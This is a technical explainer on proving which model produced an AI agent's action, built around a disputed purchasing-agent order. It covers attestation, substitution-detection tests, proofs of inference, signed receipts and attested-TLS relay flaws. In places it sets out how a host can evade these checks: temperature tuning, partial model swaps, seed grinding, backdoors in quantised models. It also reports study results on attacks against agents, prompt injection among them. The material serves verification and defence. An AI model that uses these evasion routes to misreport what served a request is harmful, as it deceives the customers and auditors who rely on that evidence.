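An attested machine may also forward the request to another machine, as Tinfoil's service openly does. The customer's software verifies a router, which runs in its own protected machine, and the router verifies the model's machine before forwarding the prompt. The router's measured program contains a fixed list that links each model name to a software repository, so Tinfoil can't point a name at a different repository without changing the router's measurement.

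The list doesn't fix the version, however. The router accepts the repository's latest release, so Tinfoil could publish a release with new weights without changing the router's measurement. Google's redirected model names have a similar problem, except that Tinfoil's new release would appear in a public log. The router also publishes the release and expected measurement for each machine it uses, and every response identifies the machine that served it. A manufacturer that expected a dispute would have to save the router's record and the machine's identity on the night of the order, because the router publishes only current information.

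A large model may need to run on several machines at once, each holding part of the weights. A report from one machine covers only that machine, so the supplier needs evidence for the whole group and for the links between its machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of links between accelerators from their design.

#### One model with several hashes

Modelwrap computes its salt from the model's name and version, so a copy of identical files under another account gets a different root hash. A newer packing format also changes the root hash, as does an edit to the tokenizer or chat template, which the image usually includes.

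A quantised copy is a harder case because its parameters differ from the original's. The supplier may want to know whether a 4-bit file comes from the model that the manufacturer promised to use. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed record that contains the hashes of both versions, the conversion tool and the rounding error in each layer. Unusually large errors could be a sign of tampering. Sharif cites research in which attackers hid harmful behaviour in quantised models with a success rate of 88.7%, so approval of the full-precision model shouldn't automatically extend to every quantised copy. The proposal was an individual internet draft that expired in October 2026.

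### Case A: weights that anyone can rebuild

With open weights, the supplier doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's hash, because an auditor can rebuild the image with the same packing format, compare the root hashes, and then check the launch measurement in the inference server's report.

If everything matches, and the auditor has checked the container and its settings, the manufacturer can't have replaced planner-v2 with a cheaper model on that machine, because that would have changed the measurement. The cloud company can't have altered the files on the disk either. Both conclusions depend on the security of the processor, in which attacks such as DDRop have exposed weaknesses.

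A Hugging Face version identifies exact files, but anybody can open an account and upload a model called planner-v2, so the developer has to vouch for the name. If the developer signed the files, the auditor can check the signature against the identity the developer normally uses.

### Case B: closed weights that stay the same

The developer in Case B won't publish its weights, so nobody outside can rebuild the image. The developer can still publish the root hash, and Modelwrap can build and encrypt an image from private files. Suppose the manufacturer tested the model in March and saved an attestation report containing that hash. If the report from the night of the order contains the same hash, the weights hadn't changed, and the manufacturer can't blame an unannounced update for the bearings.

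Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a published hash keeps a file secret only as long as nobody can guess the whole file. This could expose a developer who passes off a renamed open model as proprietary, because an outsider could pack the open files in the same way, hash them and look for a match.

The hash doesn't show what the weights are. Imamura calls a program's hash "just an identifier", and a customer who can't inspect the program has to trust its developer for everything else. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) examines a related problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement about private weights without revealing them. The verifier accepts the proof if some set of weights matches the published commitment and produces the output, even if those weights define a trivial computation rather than a real language model.

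Imamura proposes running an automated audit inside a protected machine, which would sign the result together with the hash of the private files. The supplier could then learn, without seeing the model, that the model with this hash had passed a given test. So far Imamura has built this only for a security check on Python code, though the design also allows for model weights. A developer could still run many audits and show only the good results, so the supplier should decide in advance which tests it requires.

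A commercial service from Cohere already comes close to what the supplier needs. In September 2026, the company began offering its own models on attested machines with Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director as saying that every inference returns a report on the hardware, software and security policies. The quoted description doesn't mention the weights, and Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only at startup. Cohere plans to open its serving software to auditors. If that software hashed the weights and included the hash in the report, a customer could tell when the weights changed.

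Cohere would still supply the name, as the developer would in Case B. On release day, the developer could record its endorsement of planner-v2, including the root hash, in a public log that nobody can rewrite. After a $38,000 mistake, the developer could not then claim that the hash in the supplier's records belonged to another model.

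## Checking the model without trusting the host

A root hash in an attestation report is evidence about the weights only if the supplier trusts the processor that signed the report. In Case B, the developer may not offer a report. The supplier, or an auditor it hires, then has to look for evidence in the model's answers or in the computation behind them.

Like biometric sensors, these checks have two error rates:

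- The false match rate is how often a check accepts the wrong model as the claimed one.
- The false non-match rate is how often a check rejects the right model.

Studies of language models use "false alarm" to mean a false non-match and "power" to mean one minus a test's false match rate.

Otsuka and colleagues note that a model's behaviour gives no fixed reference to check against, unlike a fingerprint, which changes little between enrolment and login. An auditor therefore has to allow for honest variation, and a dishonest provider can use that allowance to avoid detection.

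### Comparing answers

Suppose planner-v2 is an open model, and the manufacturer buys access to it from a hosting company. An auditor can download the weights, send the same prompts to the host's API and to its own copy, and compare the answers. Both copies pick words partly at random, so the answers will differ even if the host is honest.

A two-sample test measures whether they differ too much. One common version counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance between the API and the reference copy is then

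*D* = (average matches between API answers) + (average matches between reference answers) − 2 × (average matches across the two groups).

If answers share 12 tokens on average both within and across the groups, *D* = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different groups share only 9, *D* = 6, which suggests that different models wrote them.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried this test against a provider that randomly sends some requests to another model. With 20% of requests diverted, the test did no better than chance. It was also prone to false non-matches, because the same model on a reputable host could look quite different from the reference copy.

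The rank test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor uses its own copy of the model to generate many answers to the same prompt, typically 100, and ranks the API's answer among them by how likely it is under that copy. If the API serves the right model, every rank should come up about equally often across prompts.

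*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. Some hosts scored only 61–72% similarity to the reference on coarse measures of how the model calls tools. This matters for a purchasing agent, which places orders through tool calls, but such a difference may come from a faulty setup rather than a cheaper model.

#### A test that allows for honest settings

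Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these causes. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a few hundred ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. It runs every answer through its own copy of the claimed model. For each token, it calculates how surprising the token was (*s*) and how much surprise the model expected at that point (*H*).
3. It adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each answer a score, *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²). An answer with a total excess of 17 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 3.4.
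4. It finds the one temperature (the setting for randomness) that brings the scores closest to zero overall. This removes much of the effect of the host's own settings.
5. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are too many. The limit comes from running the right model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

Mei and colleagues collected answers for two open models from 26 ordinary endpoints run by independent hosts. With 200 requests per audit, the false non-match rate was at most 6.9% for any endpoint, a little above the 5% that NIST allows fingerprint sensors. To measure false matches, they mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows the results at typical user settings when a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B wrote 10% of the answers.

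| Substitute | False match rate, 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 12% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, on a third-party host | 59% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on the developer's own platform | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same model on different platforms, so the way a host serves a substitute can hide it completely. In short-answer trials with 200 requests, the two-sample and rank tests had a false match rate of 100% at this level of substitution. Mei and colleagues used their own adaptations of those tests, which had to allow for the same broad range of honest settings, so the original versions may do better in narrower conditions.

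The test also tends to miss lower-precision weights. It accepts weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits by design, because the honest configurations include them. Of the endpoints that Mei and colleagues analysed separately, eight served 4-bit weights, and the test flagged each of them in at most 1.3% of audits on short answers. A hash of the stored weight files would reveal the difference. By contrast, an endpoint that added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, though its weights may have been correct.

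An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, but the auditor needs the weights. When Mei and colleagues limited the scoring to the 20 most likely tokens, which many APIs reveal, the false match rate for the third-party host rose from 31% to 92% on long answers.

In Case B, the auditor has no reference copy. It could compare today's answers with ones it saved in March, but this would show at most that something had changed, not which model produced either set.

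#### How many requests are enough

Suppose that 1% of the right model's answers look atypical, that 40% of the cheaper model's do, and that the host sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model. The share of atypical answers is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

If the answers are independent, the number of atypical ones follows a binomial distribution. The auditor picks the lowest limit on that number that keeps the false non-match rate under 5%.

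| Requests | Flag the host if more than | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 are atypical | 1.8% | 27% |
| 200 | 5 are atypical | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 400 | 8 are atypical | 2.1% | 0.2% |

About 600 requests would bring the false match rate below 1 in 10,000, NIST's limit for fingerprint sensors. A more similar substitute would take more requests to detect. If 2% of its answers looked atypical, the overall share of atypical answers would rise only from 1% to 1.1%, and a few hundred requests would provide almost no evidence of the substitution.

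### Recomputing the answer from a shared seed

The auditor can do much better if it knows the random numbers behind an answer. Computers generate these from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the model, the settings and a seed.
2. For each token, the provider's model gives every candidate a score. The server adds a random number from the seed to each score, scaled by the temperature, and picks the highest total.
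3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy in one pass. This gives it the scores at every position, and often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the text did.
4. The auditor adds the same random numbers and finds the token it would have picked at each position.
5. It calculates a margin, which is the total for its own token minus the total for the provider's token. If the tokens are the same, the margin is zero.
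6. It averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest runs.

The method has to tolerate small numerical differences. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order differs between GPUs, and it can change on a single GPU when it is handling more requests. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in its choice of words, and produced 80 different answers.

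Suppose the next token in an order is the quantity. The auditor's GPU computes a total of 5.30 for "40" and 5.29 for "400". On the provider's GPU, rounding lowers the total for "40" to 5.28, so the agent orders 400. The auditor would treat the margin of 0.01 as harmless noise. A token from the wrong seed might have a total of 3.1 and a margin of 2.2.

In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the reference almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text at 8-bit precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

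A wider tolerance for differences in hardware and software reduces false non-matches but lets more small changes through. When Karvonen and colleagues counted both A100 and H200 GPUs as honest, the simple average no longer caught a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. One honest software package produced differences as large as the 8-bit memory did, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

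Seeded recomputation adds no computing work for the provider, and it covers the sampling step, which a hash of the weights doesn't. It requires a shared seed unless the randomness is turned off. Without a shared seed, an auditor can check the average surprise of the tokens instead, but a provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until the average looks right.

The auditor also needs to know who chose the seed. If the model produces a particular short order once in 1,000 tries, someone who tests 5,000 seeds has a 99% chance of finding one that yields it. The manufacturer could use that seed to make a hand-typed order look like the model's output. Setting the seed before the prompt, or letting the supplier contribute to it, would prevent this.

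### Fingerprints of activations

A model's output tokens reveal little about its internal computation, because two slightly different models usually pick the same next token. The activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, reveal more. A provider can save a compact fingerprint of the activations for an auditor to recompute later.

TOPLOC, an early method of this kind, records the 128 largest activations in the final layer and their positions. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know. In simplified form,

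*f* = *P*·*a*,

where *a* has at least 4,096 numbers in a modern model and *f* may have only 8. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so similar activations have similar fingerprints. The auditor accepts the answer if the distance between the provider's fingerprint and its own is small enough.

This method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens in the best case. Detection was again harder when the provider and auditor used different GPUs. With the provider on an A100 and the auditor on an H200, detecting 8-bit memory on the noisiest model took tens of tokens and 7.25 bytes of fingerprint per token. TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token for the same accuracy.

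Fingerprints don't show where the text came from, which is a serious weakness in a dispute. An employee could type the $38,000 order by hand, run planner-v2 over the finished text and save the activations, and the fingerprint would match perfectly. Fingerprints still work against a host that wants to cut costs, because this trick requires running the right model and so saves no money.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that fingerprints and seeded recomputation suit an auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed. SVIP, another such method, has the same limit. A customer of a closed model doesn't have these things, so in Case B the developer would have to let an outside auditor use its weights.

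### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference removes that requirement. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them as a hash does. With each answer it can then supply a proof that the committed weights produced this text from this prompt. In symbols, the statement is

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the answer, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the seed. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the weights stay private.

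Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that the product of two large matrices, *W* and *X*, is *Y*. The verifier can pick a random vector *v* and check whether

*W*·(*X*·*v*) = *Y*·*v*.

This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. If the numbers come from a finite set of size *q* with suitable arithmetic, a false *Y* passes with a probability of at most 1/*q*. Modern proof systems apply related checks to the whole model, and they don't require the verifier to have *W*:

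1. The provider runs the model and records the intermediate results.
2. It commits to that record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. A hash of the commitments determines the random checks, which prevents the provider from choosing convenient ones.
4. The verifier confirms that the equations hold at the random points and that the weights in them match the published commitment.

A provider that ran other weights could pass the random checks only by luck. For the proof system in Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the probability of this in the underlying interactive protocol is 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹. The verifier doesn't need to trust the host or the processor, but does rely on the mathematics, a correct verifier program, and having the right commitment.

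#### How fast proofs are now

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical. They cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, based on one proof per token. By November 2026, two systems could produce proofs for larger models in minutes.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B |
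| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with outside researchers and released in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and that each commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The cost per GPU was about 72 times higher than for ordinary serving, and 94 times higher under the heaviest load. The team proved the protocol's security properties in the proof assistant Lean, but doesn't guarantee that the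 paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which would hardly matter for a $38,000 order. The developer could also wait for a dispute before making the proof, if it had kept the prompt, the seed and the weights.

Other provers are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large on 32 processor threads. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer so that many machines can prove in parallel, and each layer's proof is a few kilobytes.

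#### What the proof covers

The two large systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, but to a looser standard. Sable's proof covers every token, the random choices and the point at which the reply stops. The supplier would need every token checked for an order in which one digit can add thousands of dollars.

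Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open weights, as in Case A, while FlashProve can also work for Case B.

Both systems replace the usual floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs one exact result. This changes the model, and Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. If an honest provider served the ordinary version and later tried to prove the answer with the whole-number version, the texts might not match and the proof would fail, which would be a false non-match. Solberg's solution is to serve customers the whole-number version from the start.

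#### Checking only samples

Song wants to leave the ordinary model in place. In FlashProve-Next, the server records its computation as it runs, and a separate program later proves randomly chosen parts of it, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is bad, *k* samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)*ᵏ*.

With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, a cheating provider has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping detection. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹. The full scheme takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times the resources.

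The scheme guarantees nothing below its threshold, so at the default of 0.5 a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That limit is sensible for catching a host that secretly runs a cheaper model, but it could miss a change from "40" to "400", which may take only one token. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds for a reduced set of 153 samples from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

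*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further in trading certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate results and reveals a few along randomly chosen paths. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof in the older system zkLLM. The proof was larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB, and the method's security depends on different models having measurably different activations. The proof also reveals some of the weights, so the method suits open models better than closed ones.

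### Deriving the weights from a key

All these methods start with a trained model and look for evidence that it ran. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, proposed in August to make the model's weights a product of the agent's private key:

*W* = HKDF(*sk*, *tag*),

where HKDF is a standard function that turns one secret into a long series of random-looking numbers. The agent publishes a hash of the weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that they came from its key. At every later step, a public blockchain rejects an action if the weights don't match that hash. Suzuki ran such an agent for 2.36 days on a test network, and the network rejected a version with substituted weights.

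For the purchasing agent, this would connect the signature on an order to the weights without any trusted hardware. But Suzuki's network has only 416 weights, and they are untrained, fixed random values produced from the key.

A language model's weights come from training on text, and no practical method could find a key that generates them. A 256-bit key can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ sets of weights, while a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion possible sets, so almost none of them correspond to any key. The manufacturer also couldn't replace a stolen key without replacing the model. A thief with the key could generate the same weights, so the scheme doesn't distinguish between two copies of an agent.

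### An average or a single answer

The supplier wants to know about the single reply that led to the order at 2:14, but most of the methods that take less computation give evidence about many replies taken together.

| Method | What the evidence covers | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output test | An average over hundreds of answers | The weights and access to the API |
| Seeded recomputation | An average over hundreds or thousands of tokens, which may come from one long answer | The weights, the prompt and the seed |
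| Activation fingerprint | One answer, but not how the text originated | The weights, the prompt and the saved fingerprint |
| Spot-checked proof | One answer, except for changes below the threshold | The commitment, the request, the reply and the proof |
| Full proof of every token | One complete answer | The commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof |

If an output test correctly shows that the host sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, there is still a 10% chance that the cheaper model chose the bearings, and more test prompts won't change that. Seeded recomputation could help if the agent wrote a long explanation with its order. But if the reply was only 40 tokens long, the claimed model would typically produce fewer than one mismatch and a slightly altered model fewer than two, a difference too small to settle a dispute.

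## Tying one action to the attested model

In Case A, the supplier can now have a valid attestation report, which shows that an inference server started with planner-v2, and a valid signature, which shows that the manufacturer's agent process sent the order. But nothing connects the two. The manufacturer could leave the attested server idle while a cheaper model on another machine chose the bearings or an employee typed the order by hand.

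A signed receipt can tie an action to the attested model. The attested server signs a short record of each reply it produces, and the agent process attaches that record to the order.

### How an inference receipt works

Suppose the order is for 400 bearings at $80 each and 300 shaft seals at $20 each, which comes to $38,000.

1. When the inference server starts, its measured software creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into the attestation report.
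2. At 2:13, the agent process asks the supplier for a fresh nonce.
3. The agent process sends the nonce to the inference server with the prompt, which includes the stock figures.
4. The model replies with an order for 400 bearings and 300 seals. The server signs a receipt and returns it with the reply.
5. At 2:14, the agent process sends the supplier the order, the model's reply, the receipt and the attestation report. It signs all of this with its own key.

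If *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply, *n* the nonce and *V* the hash of the weights, the receipt's signature is

*r* = Sign(*sk*ₘ, *V* ‖ H(*x*) ‖ H(*y*) ‖ *n*),

where *sk*ₘ is the private key from step 1. As in Imamura's design, the supplier can rely on *V* because server code that anyone can inspect computed it. The supplier sees only a hash of the prompt, so the manufacturer can keep its stock figures private unless there is a dispute.

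Phala, a company that runs models on protected servers, describes a similar arrangement in its *Confidential AI API* documentation. The service creates a signing key inside the protected machine, includes the public key in the attestation and signs every result.

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposed a common format in March. A simplified receipt for the order might contain:

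```
iat                    2:13, when the model finished
eat_nonce              the supplier's nonce
model_id               planner-v2
model_hash             the hash of the weights
request_hash           the hash of the prompt
response_hash          the hash of the reply
attestation_doc_hash   the hash of the server's attestation report
sequence_number        4127
```

The sequence number goes up with each receipt until the server restarts. An operator could ask the model for an order ten times and submit only the reply it liked. An auditor who asked for every receipt from that night would find either the other nine or a gap in the numbers.

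AIR makes the nonce optional, but a supplier that expects disputes should insist on one. The format supports only Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX, so a server with an AMD processor would need another format. AIR was an individual proposal that expired in September 2026. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* adds the system prompt to the signed statement, so the statement would also reveal a change in the agent's standing instructions.

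### Checking the $38,000 order in Case A

Before accepting the order, the supplier or its verifier works through the chain:

| Check | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|
| A processor on the approved list signed the report | The report is a forgery or comes from an unknown machine |
| The launch measurement matches the reference value | The server started with other software or weights |
| The report contains the hash of the receipt key | The receipt comes from a different machine |
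| The receipt's signature is valid and its weights hash is planner-v2's | Somebody edited the receipt, or another model wrote the reply |
| The nonce is the one from 2:13, and nobody has used it before | The receipt belongs to an earlier order |
| The reply matches its hash and asks for 400 bearings and 300 seals | The agent process changed the order or attached the wrong reply |
| The agent's signature covers the order and the receipt | Somebody else combined them |

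If every check succeeds, the supplier has good evidence that planner-v2, with one exact set of weights, wrote this order after 2:13 and that it was sent using the manufacturer's agent key. This evidence depends on the processor's security, which physical attacks such as DDRop can defeat.

The third check is easy to forget. Tsyrulnikov's procedure for verifying a receipt covers its format, signature, contents and the verifier's own policies. The verifier must separately check the attestation report and whether the receipt key belongs to it. Suppose the manufacturer creates a key on an ordinary laptop, writes a receipt that names planner-v2, and copies in the hash of a genuine report. If the supplier accepts the laptop's public key, the receipt passes the whole procedure.

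The sixth check requires the manufacturer to give the supplier the model's complete reply, including any remarks about how much the manufacturer would have been willing to pay, because the hash in AIR covers all of it. The manufacturer could avoid revealing such remarks by having the model put only the order in its final reply.

### Case B stops at the developer's word

The developer in Case B can sign its replies even without attested hardware. *AEX* (2026) proposes that a model's API add to its normal response a signed statement that ties the output to the request. An intermediary that changes the request or the output can sign a receipt for the change.

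This would settle some disputes, because the manufacturer couldn't present a reply from another conversation as the source of the order, and the developer couldn't deny sending the reply that led to it. But AEX assumes that the supplier trusts whoever signs. The signature would still be valid if the developer sent the prompt to a cheaper model and signed the answer as planner-v2's.

The supplier also needs the developer to run the model on attested machines and let outsiders check them. Phala offers a service like this. Its attested gateway forwards each request and issues a receipt with hashes of the exact request and response. The receipt also records whether the gateway verified the machine that received the request. Phala warns that this entry is only the gateway's assertion until the customer fetches and checks the underlying evidence. Ordinary web clients don't do this checking, and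 Phala also warns that the available evidence varies by provider.

Somebody also has to save the evidence on the night of the order. NanoGPT, which resells access to models, found in its tests that receipts from RedPill, one of the services it uses, were gone within a day. A supplier that first asks questions three weeks later would be too late. The supplier couldn't fetch a Phala receipt itself anyway, because that requires the credential used for the original request.

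### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A receipt covers the content of one exchange. Many systems attest the connection instead, so the client checks the server once and then trusts everything the server sends. This method, called attested TLS, has had serious problems.

When a TLS connection opens, the two sides exchange temporary public values in a handshake and calculate a shared secret, which they use to encrypt their traffic. The server proves its name with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which is supposed to describe the machine at the other end.

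Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, explain how this can fail. The certificate and the report may both be genuine but belong to different machines. An attacker between the client and the real server can then read the client's request, relay it and return the real answer, so the client gets the result it expected and does not detect the attack.

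*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines designs in which the server sends its report during the handshake. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for flaws, to model seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and finds all seven insecure. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) describes the core problem as tying evidence to a server that has not yet authenticated itself.

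The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. By September, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published entries, three of them critical, though some of the 14 describe the same flaw in different databases. One affected TLS draft was withdrawn by its authors in July. In September, the company Privasys moved two of its implementations to attestation after the handshake.

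The attack requires a private key that should stay inside the attested machine, and researchers disagree about how hard that key is to get. *TEE Anchor* argues that in robust designs, under its assumptions, an attacker can get it only through physical access. Proof that a trustworthy organisation owns the machine would then prevent relaying as well. Sardar and colleagues hold that this method fails even without physical access. They point out that software typically generates the key, so a faulty source of random numbers could make it predictable.

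There are several proposed remedies:

- **Attest after the handshake.** Sardar and colleagues recommend this. In the version that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented in March, the client requests the evidence once the connection is open, and the TLS handshake stays as it is.
- **Combine several keys.** Ritz (2026), in *Factor-based Attestation and Credential Transport Scheme (FACTS) over TLS 1.3*, likens this to multi-factor authentication for machines. The server has one key for its identity and another for receiving secrets, and both sides change the connection's keys once the evidence passes. Sardar's July slides list FACTS among the vulnerable drafts.
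- **Attest the temporary value itself.** Gu and colleagues' system checks that the server's value for the current connection came from the protected machine, and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. They ran it on a real confidential virtual machine with a Hygon processor. Small requests took 57–66% less time than with an existing design that wraps one encrypted connection inside another.

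Relaying harms privacy more than it harms the evidence about the disputed order. The real server still computed the reply and signed its hash, so an attacker in between could read the prompt but couldn't change 400 bearings to 4,000 without invalidating the receipt. A supplier that relied only on an attested connection would have no signed record of the reply, and the attestation report might describe a machine that had nothing to do with the order.

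### Evidence that gets past a proxy

An attested connection also ends at the first proxy that decrypts it. If that proxy is the supplier's gateway, the ordering system behind it receives no evidence about the sender's machine.

Reddy and Ritz (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Attestation*, propose sending the evidence in an HTTP header, which a gateway can pass along. With its order, the agent process would send its identity token, its proof token and evidence from the machine it runs on. The evidence contains the same public key as the identity token and uses the proof token's unique number as its nonce. In a variant, a verifier checks the evidence first and the agent process sends the signed result.

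This evidence describes the sender's machine. For the supplier, the sender is the agent process, so the header wouldn't replace a receipt from the inference server.

According to the IETF's minutes of the July 2026 WIMSE meeting, a participant named Usama objected to the proposal, saying that the evidence has to be connected to the session, and referred to a CVE. Reddy replied that each request has a unique nonce, which ties the evidence to the request. Another participant, Hank, thought combining evidence about a platform with evidence about a key was very complex.

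Reddy's reply suits a supplier with a gateway, because the ordering system never shares a session with the agent process. But the agent's machine chooses the nonce, so an intruder with brief access to the machine could prepare evidence in advance. The agent process would still need to use WIMSE's signed HTTP requests to stop a compromised gateway from changing the quantity. A malicious gateway could also remove the header, so a supplier that requires attestation has to refuse any order without the header.

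Another draft, *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (2026), would put the evidence in the identity token instead. That means fewer items to match, but such a token can last for hours, so the measurement might be old by 2:14.

### Action evidence packages

A receipt records what the model wrote, but not who authorised the order or what happened afterwards. An action evidence package is a signed record of all three, written by the agent's own software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares the package to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew and hardware evidence to the sealed flight recorder, and proposes combining the two.

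The latest version of the format is in an individual internet draft from August, Sokolov's *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026). For the bearings, the main fields would be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Authority | The hash of the manager's mandate |
| Action | The hash of the order |
| Outcome | The hash of the supplier's confirmation |
| Previous record (optional) | The hash of the agent's last record |
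| Platform evidence | The hash of the machine's evidence or of a verifier's result |

To prevent anyone from swapping the outcome later, the machine's TPM also signs a hash of it.

A reviewer then judges separately whether the order was authorised and what state the machine was in. If the manager's mandate required approval above $5,000 and nobody gave it, the $38,000 order would be unauthorised even if it came from an approved machine. A $4,000 order within the mandate would be authorised, but Sokolov would call the machine's state "contested" if its measurements indicated different weights.

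Sokolov tested the idea twice, both times with a software TPM emulator. The first test used a simple mock verifier and a made-up model hash.

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model hash | Contested |
| An old signed statement replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome attached to a genuine statement | Rejected |

The second test, in the August draft, used the open-source verifier Veraison, which accepted the expected state and rejected both a changed measurement and a corrupted statement. But Veraison's standard procedure for TPMs didn't compare the nonce in the evidence with the expected one, so it could have accepted an old statement. Sokolov didn't test this. A supplier that uses a ready-made verifier should therefore test whether it rejects a replayed statement.

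These tests show that the cryptographic links can work, but they involved no security hardware, real model or real order. Sokolov also stresses that linking a record to a machine doesn't make the record true. If the agent's software records the wrong outcome, the TPM will still sign the hash of that record. The supplier can check the record against its own log, but this kind of check is harder when an action affects only the operator's systems.

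Hashing an action's details doesn't always keep them private. A competitor who knew the product, the price and the format of the order could hash every quantity from 1 to 10,000 and look for a match. Sokolov suggests considering a secret value, added to the data before hashing, to prevent this.

### A simulated model swap

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured what such checks stop when someone attacks the agent. They simulated eight universities, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid, and ran the attacks in two of the universities. A checkpoint outside the model verifies the sender's key and certificate, compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, and then applies rules to each database request.

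For each attack, they tried five wordings on five models, three times each. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a harmful version | 79% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an old transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Someone hides instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

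The first row is most relevant to the bearings. The substitute model did its assigned job, so nothing in the conversation revealed the swap, and only an outside check caught it.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, though, because the checkpoint ran in the same program as the agents and used no security hardware. It compared the running model with the approved one, which took 0.2 microseconds. A host that misreported its model would pass, and in the dispute over the bearings, the manufacturer is the party with a reason to misreport it.

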